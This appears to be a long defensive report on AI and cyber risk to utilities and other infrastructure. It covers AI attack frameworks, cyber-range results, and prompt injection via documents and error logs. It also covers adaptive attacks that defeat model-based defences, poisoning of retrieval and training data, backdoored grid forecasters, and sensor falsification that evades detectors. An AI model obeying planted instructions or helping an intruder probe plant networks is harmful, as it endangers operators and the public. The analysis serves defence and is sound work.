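CISA reported in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) that by November 2026 it had responded to "numerous incidents" involving ARTEX and similar frameworks. The victims included federal civilian agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. CISA gave no total, and a spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies were affected (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*).

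Other alerts name more specific targets:

- Attacks on South Korean financial institutions exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people, according to the FBI.
- Microsoft found evidence that prominent Chinese state-backed groups were using ARTEX, Greig reported. It had already published an analysis of criminals using it against the financial sector.
- Google saw attackers use Cairn, another framework, against US aerospace companies.
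- ARTEX was reportedly behind a breach of the European Commission in October, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*.

The size of one widely reported case is uncertain. The FBI's first alert said that a compromise affecting customers of ConnectWise, a backup provider, "enabled access" to more than 2,250 downstream customer accounts. JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), published six days later, said it had resulted in "attempted sign-ins" to those accounts. An attempted sign-in is much less serious than a successful one, and the later wording is safer to rely on.

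Companies that help victims recover from attacks told Reuters that they had seen 30% to 100% more breaches over the previous month than a year earlier. The timing fits the spread of the frameworks, but the figure covers all breaches, not only those involving AI. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks specifically since September, with organisations in several sectors reporting incidents, according to Martin.

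These reports probably overcount clumsy attacks relative to careful ones. ARTEX produces bursts of traffic that are easy to notice, and some attackers leave its name in the requests they send. The NCSC warns that future frameworks may be harder to notice. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan an attack and carries it out by hand may leave no sign of AI.

#### Three hours

According to Greig, attackers in some incidents handled by Canada's Cyber Centre took less than three hours to go from choosing a target to gaining privileged access to its cloud systems. Privileged access means access through an account that can change settings and other people's permissions. The FBI gives the same figure for some ARTEX intrusions. The figure describes fast cases and is not an average.

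Three hours gives a bank with round-the-clock monitoring a long time to respond, but a utility's only security employee may have gone home at 5 pm. If the attack starts at 6 pm, the intruder could have an administrator's account by 9 pm and keep it for 11 hours before anyone arrives at 8 am. In *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026), Louis Eichenbaum of the security company ColorTokens said that a rural hospital or water utility may have a handful of IT staff and nobody watching alerts overnight. Harry Thomas of Frenos said that whoever receives a 2 am alert may also have to work out what they can disconnect without stopping the water supply.

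Most of the published ARTEX activity is on websites, cloud accounts and business networks, at levels 4 and 5 of the Purdue model. Dragos has described an attempt to go further, in which an intruder broke into the IT systems of a water utility serving the Monterrey area of Mexico in January 2026, then used Anthropic's Claude to investigate the network. With the model's help, the intruder identified an industrial gateway and a platform for managing industrial equipment, and researched how to get into them, Alspach reported. An intruder who knows only office networks might previously have got stuck at identifying such systems, though identifying them doesn't give the intruder control of the equipment.

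### How capable is AI in controlled tests?

Incident reports rarely show how much of an attack the AI did or how often it failed. In controlled tests, researchers give every attacker the same target and measure what each one achieves.

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested ten human professionals, six existing AI agents and their own new agent, ARTEMIS, on a live university network of about 8,000 machines. ARTEMIS found nine valid flaws and came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Some versions cost $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 for a professional tester. About one in five of its reports was wrong, and it struggled with graphical screens. That weakness would have hindered it against industrial software, which people often operate through a graphical screen, but the test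 dates from December 2025 and newer models are considerably stronger.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, builds simulated networks called cyber ranges. A model starts with little or no access and has to complete a chain of steps, so one failure can block everything after it. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), the institute tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two ranges:

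- **A corporate network with 32 steps.** On the same computing budget, the average number of completed steps rose from 1.7 for the oldest model to 9.8 for the newest. The best single run reached step 22.
- **An industrial control system with 7 steps.** The newest models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and no run got past 3.

Those results are already out of date. By 1 December 2026 two models had solved Zero Energy, the hardest range AISI has built, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Test designers normally leave at least one deliberate way in, but AISI left none, so the models had to find a weakness nobody had planted. The NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" and, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, told all organisations to reassess their risk.

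#### How a range differs from a real plant

The two earlier ranges had no defenders responding to the attack, so a model could make any amount of noise without being disconnected. At a well-run plant, someone might notice the noise and disconnect the model within minutes. A real plant also has old equipment, undocumented wiring and mechanical protections that a simulation may leave out. To cause a particular kind of harm, an attacker has to understand the process as well as the network. For example, an attacker trying to overdose a town's water with chlorine would need to know how the plant measures the dose and what would trip an alarm.

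Some differences between cyber ranges and real plants favour the attacker, however. A small utility with nobody on duty at night isn't much better defended than an undefended range, and its old equipment may have more weaknesses than a network researchers built recently. Attackers can also try thousands of plants and need only one easy target, whereas a model in a range has to break into the network it is given.

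Solving a range is therefore good evidence that a model can carry out a long attack, but weak evidence of how often it would succeed against a plant with good monitoring. To estimate that, AISI or someone else would have to run the same models against a range with active defenders and realistic industrial equipment, and publish the success rate.

### Has AI changed only speed and scale?

CISA says that agentic offensive frameworks let attackers work faster, against more organisations and along more paths, but don't change their techniques or the vulnerabilities they target. If that's right, operators mostly need to do familiar security work more thoroughly.

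The incidents largely support CISA's view. Martin reported that the NCSC found that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The engineering consultancy 1898 & Co. points out that AA26-231A names no new vulnerability and is about what attackers can now do rather than a defect in a product. The FBI could also match the ARTEX activity it observed to entries in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques.

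The catalogue is weaker evidence than it looks because its entries are broad. "Exploit Public-Facing Application" covers both a flaw that the vendor fixed five years ago and one discovered yesterday. An attack that matches this entry uses an old technique but may exploit a new flaw.

#### Unknown flaws

A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before the vendor has a fix. According to Greig, Amazon reported in November that Chinese hackers had allegedly used Cairn to find one while breaking into several universities in Asia. If Amazon is right, CISA's statement has at least one exception, involving a framework that CISA names in the same alert. The Zero Energy result makes further exceptions likely, though a weakness in a test network could be a bad setting rather than an unknown flaw in a product.

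Software companies are also fixing far more flaws than before, partly because AI helps find them. In a speech reported by Martin (2026) in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, NCSC chief executive Richard Horne said the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand flaws in one month. Experts hadn't yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. But attackers can search the same code, and attacks through unknown flaws (zero-days) are harder to recognise than attacks through known ones, which may partly explain why most incident reports don't mention zero-days.

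#### Specialist knowledge

CISA's claim also doesn't cover who can carry out an attack. Samuel Linares, who leads OT security at Accenture, told Alspach that someone who knows nothing about OT can use the newest models as a guide to "very dangerous things". Linares and the other specialists Alspach interviewed work for companies that sell security services or products, and they rely mostly on professional judgement. But the Monterrey case and AA26-231A both support their view, because in each, AI supplied knowledge of industrial equipment that an attacker would otherwise have had to learn.

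AI can lower the cost of expertise enough that attackers exploit a flaw they used to ignore. Suppose a rare pump controller has a published flaw, and exploiting it takes two weeks of a specialist's time, worth $10,000. An attacker who expects to extort $4,000 from a small utility won't bother. If AI reduces the cost to $200, the same attack makes a profit of $3,800, so the utility is now exposed even though neither its systems nor the flaw has changed.

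Scale can have a similar effect. As a hypothetical example, suppose one attempt in 500 succeeds. A person who makes 10 attempts a week would get into a system about once a year, while a framework that makes 1,000 attempts a week would get into about two systems a week. Saying that the tools add "only speed and scale" can therefore be accurate and still understate the danger.

In an earlier forecast for the period to 2027, the NCSC got much of this right. It expected AI to improve existing techniques rather than create new ones, and most groups to repurpose commercial and open-source models. It also expected that, in the near term, only highly capable states would be able to use AI's full potential in advanced attacks. That last judgement now looks less secure, because the FBI says people with minimal expertise can use ARTEX to run sophisticated campaigns against several targets at once. In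 its 2026 annual review, the NCSC expects AI-powered malware to hit UK infrastructure by 2028, according to *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026).

CISA's claim is a good guide to the attacks of autumn 2026, but it is risky to assume it will hold for a system that will run for 20 years. Taking the pump controller off the internet protects it against both the known flaw and any undiscovered ones, because attackers can't reach them directly. A hospital's patient portal has to stay online, and it may still have an unknown flaw after its operator installs every available update, so the operator also has to limit what an intruder could reach from the portal.

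## How can attackers turn an operator's own AI against it?

An attacker who can change the documents or readings that the water utility's maintenance assistant uses may be able to change its advice without breaking into a controller. Attackers can also get in through the suppliers of the model and the software around it.

| Route | How it could reach the water utility | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
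| Prompt injection | A fake service bulletin contains text that the assistant follows as an instruction | Field use against AI reviewers of research papers; laboratory tests on industrial documents |
| Corrupted data | Someone alters the records a model learns from, or the manuals the assistant searches | Laboratory tests, including on water-treatment data |
| Compromised supplier | An update or add-on has hidden harmful behaviour | Malicious add-ons in the field; laboratory tests on grid forecasting |
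| Manipulated sensor readings | False vibration readings make a failing pump look healthy | Laboratory tests on engine and plant data |

### Prompt injection through documents and logs

In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) tested a situation close to the utility's. They gave five language models six kinds of industrial paperwork task, such as turning sensor logs and technicians' notes into work orders, and planted malicious instructions. Of 3,000 attempts, 1,953 (65.1%) succeeded. Instructions at the end of the prompt worked 73.2% of the time, and instructions hidden in the source document worked 57.0% of the time. The lower figure is more relevant to most operators because an outsider can send a document more easily than edit a prompt.

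Success also depended on the attacker's goal. Telling the model to ignore its task worked in 47.7% of attempts. Telling it to replace a true value with a false one worked far more often, from 74% in procurement to 97% in predictive maintenance. Watson and colleagues suggest that a note correcting a figure looks like normal paperwork, so it seems less suspicious than an order to abandon the task. At the water utility, the false value could be the temperature at which a pump needs to stop.

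Three small open models followed the planted instructions 84% to 90% of the time, while GPT-4o followed them 56% of the time and a Claude Sonnet model 11%. Even the Claude model accepted false data in 45% of trials. In one procurement task, it detected an instruction to change a price to one cent and kept the real price of $11,040. In another, its warning that a document contained a confidential reference number included the number.

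The researchers wrote the documents for the test, and several of the models were already old, so these percentages are weak evidence about current products. The vulnerability to false corrections is more likely to last, because an assistant has to accept real corrections.

An attacker can sometimes reach an operator's AI through error logs, without sending a document. When a web application fails, it often records the input that caused the error. *LogJack* (2026) describes how an ordinary user can exploit this by typing an instruction that triggers an error. An AI agent that later investigates the error reads the instruction in the log and may carry it out if it has permission to run commands. On a hospital's patient portal, the attacker might need only the form for changing an address. Attackers could use the same trick on AI tools that sort security logs, which *Poisoning the Watchtower*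 (2026) tested.

Prompt injection has also happened outside the laboratory. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026) mentions researchers who put instructions in their papers asking AI reviewers for favourable reviews. The mechanism is the same as for a bad work order, though a biased review does less damage.

### Why is there no complete fix?

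A language model receives the developer's rules, a technician's question and pages from a manual as one stream of text. Ordinary software can keep instructions and data apart. If a customer types a command into the surname field of a billing form, well-written software stores it as text and never runs it. A language model has no such separate place for data. Developers can label a document as untrusted and train the model to give it less weight, but the label is part of the same stream of text. Training makes the model less likely to follow instructions an attacker has planted in the document, but doesn't rule this out.

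Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, found that text from a web page can compete with an agent's own rules. This was true of all four agents they examined, including one whose developers had made security a main goal. The agents resemble OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that runs on a user's own computer and can work with files, email and web services. Each time such an agent uses a tool, it adds the result to the list of messages that already holds the user's request and the agent's rules. The model reads the whole list, including any web page text, to choose its next action.

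Industrial documents make the problem harder because they are full of legitimate instructions, such as "Close the isolation valve before opening the housing", that technicians need to hear. An assistant would be useless if it ignored every instruction in a manual, so it has to judge which ones to pass on, which to act on and which to ignore. Attackers can write text to fool that judgement. A forged bulletin that changes a bolt's tightening torque from 40 to 60 newton-metres may read exactly like a real one, so the assistant can't verify who sent it from the wording alone.

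### Do defences hold when attackers adapt?

Developers often test a defence against a fixed list of planted instructions, but a real attacker can see what fails and try something else. Researchers imitate this with adaptive attacks, in which a program generates texts, scores how close the model came to obeying each one, and revises the best attempts.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, used adaptive attacks on 12 published defences against either prompt injection or jailbreaks (attempts by users to make a model break its own rules). Most of the defences' original papers reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, over 500 contest participants collectively broke all of them, while an automated search broke 69%.

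These defences mostly rely on a model to resist or recognise the attack. Progent instead uses software outside the model to restrict which tools an agent can use and how. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) found that adapting the attack didn't make it more effective against Progent.

| Defence | How it works | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks | Source of adaptive result |
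|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | As low as 1% | Above 95% | Nasr and colleagues |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | As low as 1% | Above 95% | Nasr and colleagues |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 2% | 96% | Nasr and colleagues |
| Progent | Restricts the agent's tools from outside the model | 4.2% | 2.6% | *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* |

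The Progent result comes from one hand-written style of attack, which is weaker than the automated searches in the other rows. The paper reporting it calls the contrast "suggestive, not conclusive". But *AutoDojo* (2026) found a similar contrast when it tried a cheap automated attack on five defences that had held against fixed attacks. The attack got through all of them except Progent.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups against more than 20,000 adaptive attacks designed to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks when ordinary code checked the model's replies before delivery. However, code can easily recognise a known password in a reply but would have more trouble recognising a wrong pump recommendation.

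#### The newest test

Human testers are now running out of attacks that work on the best models. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind report that attacks from a public contest succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models. They then built a stronger attacker from 16 AI agents. The agents worked in eight teams, shared notes and had up to 320 attempts at each of 100 scenarios. In one scenario, the user books a tutoring session and the attacker plants text meant to make the model record blood-pressure readings.

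| Defending model | Scenarios that withstood 150 attempts | Scenarios that withstood all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

So Gemini 4 Argon, which seems nearly immune to recycled attacks, was compromised in a third of scenarios by a capable and persistent attacker. That attacker was also Argon. Against weaker attacking models, including DeepSeek's, Argon withstood 150 attempts in at least 96% of scenarios. For now, this protects operators of the strongest models from attackers who use cheap ones, such as the DeepSeek Flash models that the FBI often found connected to ARTEX. The protection will shrink as models as capable as Argon become cheaper.

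In some ways, the test was harder on the defending models than real use would be. Google's defences outside the Gemini models were off, and the planted actions were harmless, so the models had less reason to refuse them than an instruction to open a valve. The attacking agents were also given a score for every attempt. Someone attacking the water utility's assistant wouldn't normally get these scores, though they could rent the same model and practise on it. In a separate test with Google's outside defences on, a similar attack on the older Gemini 3.6 Flash succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios, with up to 25 attempts at each.

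Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which scored poorly, are open-weight models that anyone can download. An operator that runs one on its own servers can keep sensitive plant data away from a cloud vendor, but it gets a model that is much easier to manipulate.

A failed attack doesn't prove that a system is safe. *RAISED* (2026) presents a new defence and describes an attempt to test it with an adaptive attack, which failed. The attacking software mostly got no signal that would help it improve, so the paper doesn't count the failure as evidence for the defence and calls robustness to adaptive attacks an open question. It is safer for an operator to assume that some planted instructions will succeed, so what the assistant is permitted to do matters at least as much as how well it resists them.

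### Corrupted training and reference data

An attacker can also mislead an assistant without giving it any instructions. Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a document collection and passes the best few matches to the language model. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) explains how a planted document can push genuine evidence out of the results by repeating the words of a likely question. Suppose the utility's assistant retrieves the top three matches for "pump 4 bearing noise". If three fake bulletins on that subject outrank the real manual, the manual never reaches the model. A filter for malicious instructions would not catch the bulletins, because they contain only false facts.

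Planting false claims in the documents an AI retrieves may be harder in practice than in most experiments. Working systems usually cut documents into short passages and then re-rank the results, which can separate the attacker's search terms from the false claim. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) points out that most studies simplify these steps. It also proposes an attack designed to work on systems that use them, so operators shouldn't rely on these steps for protection.

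Corrupted training data causes harm earlier, during training. An anomaly detector usually learns from records of normal operation and raises an alarm when new readings look different. If those records include an attack, the detector learns to treat it as normal. An intruder could add the attack records, or an employee could include them by mistake by exporting the wrong week from the historian database.

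In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) tested this on data from SWaT, a water-treatment plant built for security experiments. They trained 11 detectors on normal records, then retrained them after adding 1% to 10% as many attack records. They scored each detector with F1, which combines the share of attacks it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect detector scores 1.

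| Detector | F1 with clean training data | Attack records missed with clean training data | Largest loss of F1 in any test |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder (a neural network that looks at sequences) | 0.881 | 20% | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor (compares a reading with its nearest neighbours) | 0.876 | 14% | 0.660 |
| Principal component analysis (a long-established statistical method) | 0.813 | 31% | 0.045 |
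| Isolation forest (separates unusual readings with random splits) | 0.733 | 42% | 0.000 |

Adding 1% of attack records cut the neural network's score from 0.881 to 0.440, so an operator that chose the detector with the best clean score would have picked a fragile one. Isolation forest's score did not fall, but it had missed 42% of attack records from the start. Principal component analysis is arguably the best compromise in this test.

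Ozbek and colleagues added real attack records, which an outsider may not have. But they didn't design the records to fool a particular detector, so a skilled attacker could do more damage with the same number of records. They also used clean data to set each detector's alarm threshold, but an intruder who altered the historian itself might corrupt that data too.

Screening the training data for unusual values may not be enough to detect tampering. *Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design* (2026) presents a way to make a controller unstable by altering the data engineers use to design it, without changing a standard measure of how unusual the data look. Engineers could keep a protected copy of the original records and compare the data against it.

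*Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2024) showed that attackers can make medical language models give false medical information. A hospital that checks a model with general medical questions could easily miss a few false answers about one drug.

### Compromised models, libraries and updates

Most operators buy or download their models, so they have to trust work they didn't see. One danger is a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when it receives a particular trigger. As Thapa and colleagues note, such a model can pass standard checks if the test data don't contain the trigger.

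In *Mind the Intention*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) built backdoors into models that forecast output from local energy sources such as solar panels. Grid software uses these forecasts to plan how to run the local distribution network. When a trigger appears in the recent readings, the model produces a false forecast designed to disrupt those plans. The researchers chose the false forecast's timing and shape by how much it would harm the grid's operation, and based it on real historical patterns to make it look plausible.

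In experiments, one attack disrupted three grid-planning tasks. The experiments also showed that forecast error isn't a good measure of operational damage. A 10% error during the evening peak, for example, might matter more than a 20% error at 3 am. An operator that checks only average accuracy could therefore miss the most harmful errors.

However, this attack is much harder to carry out than planting a document for an assistant to read. The attacker has to corrupt the model or its training data, then get the trigger into the readings the model receives after installation. They also need to learn how the grid software responds to different forecasts.

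Attackers are already distributing malicious add-ons for AI agents. OpenClaw-style agents can install "skills", packages of instructions and sometimes code that anyone can publish. Marketplaces offer more than a million skills. Pirch and colleagues report that the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious ones in February 2026. OpenClaw itself had more than 100 published vulnerabilities, 5 of them critical, within months of its release in November 2025.

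These agents run on personal computers and ordinary office systems. The count of malicious skills doesn't show how many people installed one. Malicious skills could still reach an operator through shadow AI. An engineer at the water utility might install an agent on a work laptop to organise email, then add a skill that reads spreadsheets. If the skill is malicious, the attacker may get the engineer's files and passwords without attacking the utility's network from outside.

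A list of every component in an AI system, sometimes called an AI bill of materials, would help an operator check whether the system contains a compromised one, but Thapa and colleagues describe the tools for making these lists as immature. Digital signatures also help, but they show only who published a model and that nobody has altered it since. If an attacker corrupts the training data before the vendor signs the model, the signature will still be valid.

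### Manipulated sensor readings

An attacker who can alter sensor readings can mislead a model even if its software and training data are sound. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *ConfGuard*, studied a language-model agent that orders maintenance. A separate model estimates a machine's remaining life from sensor data, and the agent uses that estimate to decide how urgently the machine needs work. Small changes to the readings can shift the estimate enough to make a failing machine look healthy, or a healthy one look close to failure.

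When the agent had only a defensive prompt, planted text changed its decision in 29% of tests and altered readings did so in 54%. The researchers then added checks based on physics. A machine's remaining life can't increase without a repair, and it can't fall by more than one cycle for each cycle the machine runs. For example, a pump with 80 cycles left can't have 120 left after the next cycle, and it shouldn't have 30. With the checks, planted text succeeded in 0% of tests and altered readings succeeded in 12%.

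The 0% is less impressive than it looks. The checking software works out the urgency from the sensor data and rejects any other answer, so planted text can't change the urgency unless the software is faulty. But the text can still change other parts of the work order, which the checks don't cover. For instance, it might make the agent order the wrong bearing for a pump that does need a new one. The results also come from NASA's turbofan engine data, which has unusually complete machine histories.

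The agent's defensive prompt was unlikely to help against altered readings, because the readings contain no suspicious words. The physics checks rely on how machines wear out, which the attacker can't change.

#### Hiding from an anomaly detector

Attackers can also alter readings so that an anomaly detector misses a physical attack. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) cites an earlier experiment on the SWaT water-treatment system in which attackers had to falsify readings from an average of only 2.87 of 12 sensors to hide attacks from a neural network. The number depends on the method, and in another experiment the paper cites, replaying old readings worked poorly unless the attacker controlled at least 95% of the monitored values.

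Detectors may also perform differently on real plants than on simulated ones. In *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, Blakely (2026) tested 11 detectors on a simulated chemical process and on records from a real facility that circulates hot liquid sodium. Blakely altered the recorded data to imitate attacks, such as replaying earlier readings, shifting several temperature readings together or making small changes that look like an operator's. In the main comparison, the altered values stayed within each sensor's permitted range, so a simple high or low alarm could not detect them.

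Each detector was limited to false alarms on 0.1% of normal readings, or about 1.4 a day if it checks the plant once a minute. A control room could probably handle that many. At that limit, the classical statistical methods caught every altered reading in six of the seven kinds of attack on the simulator. Detection rates fell unevenly at the real facility, where the neural networks did worst.

The ranking of the detectors was more stable, so a simulator can help an operator choose between products, but not predict how often the chosen product will catch attacks at the operator's own plant. Even the results from the real facility may overstate the detectors' performance, because the imitation attacks didn't adapt to them. An operator can therefore learn little from a vendor's claim of 99% detection without knowing which plant the figure came from and how many false alarms accompanied it.

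### How one poisoned source could spread through a grid

Thapa and colleagues' electricity-grid scenario, mentioned earlier, is hypothetical and doesn't specify the unsafe action. The version below adds invented numbers to show how the error could spread.

1. **A poisoned source.** The grid operator's assistant searches manuals, incident tickets, notes on the network's layout and advisories from vendors. An attacker changes an advisory to say that a power line can carry 120 megawatts. Its real limit is 100.
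2. **A plausible recommendation.** On a stressful day, the operator needs to take a nearby line out of service. The assistant recommends switching steps that put 115 megawatts on the first line, and cites the advisory.
3. **A hurried acceptance.** The person on duty has dozens of alarms to deal with and accepts the steps, which seem to leave 5 megawatts to spare.
4. **Stress on neighbouring lines.** The line overheats and its protection disconnects it. The 115 megawatts shift to neighbouring lines, some of which are already near their limits.
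5. **Reuse of the error.** The assistant has copied the 120-megawatt figure into an incident ticket. A maintenance planner and a next-day scheduling tool both read the tickets. Staff find and correct the advisory, but the false limit is still in use the next morning.

The last step makes recovery harder than it would seem from the first four. An investigator who calls the event "data poisoning" might fix the advisory and close the case. But to stop the error completely, the operator has to trace every tool and record that used the advisory, and few operators are likely to have a list of them.

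Thapa and colleagues use five "risk dynamics" to cover the whole chain:

- **Capability emergence** is what AI newly allows attackers and defenders to do. Here, it could help the attacker write a convincing advisory.
- **Infiltration pathways** are the ways into a system through its data, models and suppliers, such as the altered advisory.
- **Cross-system propagation** is the spread of the failure, both through the physical grid and through tools that share information.
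- **Control authority** is who or what really determines the outcome. The employee has the formal power to refuse, but too little time and information to use it well.
- **Response capacity** is the organisation's ability to detect the problem, contain it and recover.

The framework is most useful as a set of questions to ask about a particular system. It doesn't measure how likely any of this is. Thapa and colleagues built it from 226 sources, but 157 of those dealt with capability emergence and only 23 with cross-system propagation. They describe the evidence on propagation as sparse, so steps 4 and 5 are the least certain part of the scenario.

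The chain can also break at several points. At step 2, software could check the 120-megawatt figure against the operator's own engineering database and reject it. Watson and colleagues recommend this kind of cross-checking between sources for industrial documents. It works only if the sources are independent. If the database updates itself from the same vendor's advisories, it will contain the same 120-megawatt figure and the check will not catch it.

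#### Many operators, one supplier

The scenario is more serious if the vendor sends the same advisory to other grid operators. Suppose 20 operators each use a separate source, and each source has a 1% chance of being compromised in a given year. On average, one operator is affected every five years, and two or more are affected in the same year about once in 60 years. If all 20 share one source with the same 1% chance, the average number of affected operators per year stays the same, but about once a century all 20 are affected together.

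The second arrangement is more dangerous even though the average is the same. A grid operator in trouble can usually get help from its neighbours, such as spare power or experienced staff. If the neighbours rely on the same false line limits, they may be in trouble too. Two operators with different assistants could share this risk without knowing it, because both assistants may run on the same model.

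Sharing a supplier can still be the better choice. A large vendor may protect its systems much better than 20 small utilities could, and it can correct an error for all of them at once. If its annual chance of compromise were 0.1% instead of 1%, the shared failure would happen about once in a thousand years. Operators would then have to weigh that rarer failure against more frequent local ones, which they can do only if vendors tell them which models and data sources their products share.

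## Does AI help defenders, and what new weaknesses does it bring?

The best evidence that AI helps defenders comes from finding and repairing flaws in software that many operators share. Because one such flaw exposes every operator, a single repair can protect them all. AI can also prove that code lacks certain kinds of flaw. The evidence that AI helps detect intruders is weaker, and a mistake in detection can also disrupt the plant.

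### Finding and repairing flaws

Software companies have long looked for flaws by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of malformed inputs and watching for crashes. Fuzzing is fast, but it may never reach code that runs only after an unusual series of inputs. A language model can read the code, guess where a check is missing and write an input to test the guess. If the program crashes, the model can write a patch. Ordinary software then checks that the patched program no longer crashes on that input and still passes its existing tests.

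DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, ran a two-year contest for AI systems that find and patch software flaws without human help. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven finalists together found 54 (86%) of the 63 flaws that organisers had planted in real open-source software, and patched 43 (68%). The 54 is a combined total, so it doesn't show how many flaws any one system would find. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Patches took an average of 45 minutes, and each task cost about $152. In the semifinal a year earlier, teams had found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%.

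The finalists then looked for real flaws and by March 2026 had found 83 in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the SQLite database, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Industrial and medical devices are harder to examine because outsiders usually get only binary code, the machine instructions without the readable source. Trail of Bits, which came second in the contest, had to build a new system for its work with the US health department examining medical devices.

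Software can break an implicit rule about how it should behave without crashing, which is called a logic bug. Suppose a hospital's patient portal shows you someone else's record if you change one digit in the web address. A fuzzer would miss this because the page loads normally, but a language model can infer that patients should see only their own records. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using language models to find such bugs, and the simplest worked best. This helps small security teams, but it also helps small groups of attackers.

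#### The queue for repairs

AI now finds flaws faster than people can check and fix them. A public dashboard from Anthropic (2026) shows what happened to the flaws its models found in open-source software in the year to 2 November 2026. Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic initially withheld from the public, found many of them.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws the models identified | 37,966 |
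| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers, with or without outside review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

The outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed. But they had reviewed only about one in six findings, and the programme prioritises the most serious flaws, so the rate could be lower for the rest. The confirmed total also includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026).

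Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. That share should rise, because patches take time. But patching was already slow in May, when they had patched 75 of 530 high- or critical-severity flaws and some had asked Anthropic to slow its reports, according to Techzine. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and a large number of reports can be hard for them to handle even when every report is valid.

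AI can write patches too, but someone still has to decide whether a patch is safe to release. For example, a patch might stop an industrial communications library from crashing by rejecting every long message. It would pass a test for the crash but disrupt operations at any plant whose controllers send long messages.

Delays in reporting are another risk. VulnCheck, a security company, found 18 cases in which maintainers had patched a flaw before Anthropic reported it. If other people can find the same flaws independently, attackers can too. Anthropic's private list would also be valuable to a thief. Nearly 33,000 possible flaws on the list had not gone to maintainers by November. Some are surely duplicates or mistakes, but a thief could start exploiting the rest before Anthropic reported them.

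### Early access to the strongest models

AI companies give some defenders early access to strong models so they can search their own software for vulnerabilities before attackers have models as capable. Anthropic's programme, Project Glasswing, began in April 2026 with about 50 partners, including Microsoft, Google, Cisco and JPMorganChase. In June it added around 150 organisations, including operators of critical infrastructure, according to Capacity's *Anthropic takes Project Glasswing to critical infrastructure operators in 15 countries* (2026). Each has to meet security requirements first, because someone who breaks into a partner's systems could misuse the model.

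Anthropic also invited US states and other government agencies to join a separate group of up to 100 members (GovTech's *Anthropic Offers States $100K in Credits to Test Mythos*, 2026). In September, OpenAI committed $1 billion to *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, a programme of subsidised access, training and technical support for organisations that protect essential services.

Early access is most useful to organisations that write or maintain software. Microsoft can search its code, fix a flaw and send the update to its customers. The hypothetical water utility writes almost no software, so it benefits mainly when its suppliers have access, and only after it installs their updates.

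### Proving that code lacks certain flaws

Fuzzing can find flaws in a program but can't prove that none remain. Even an input of only 8 bytes has about 18 quintillion possible values, and testing them all at a million per second would take more than 580,000 years. Formal verification instead treats the program as a mathematical object and proves a statement about every possible input.

Such proofs used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a verification company, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). It had four main steps:

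1. The researchers took existing fuzz tests from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for testing open-source software. Each test sends inputs to a library through a particular entry point.
2. They compiled each test and its library into a program for RISC-V, a type of processor. They then wrote a formal statement that the program would exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers build into the code), for any input under 64 MB.
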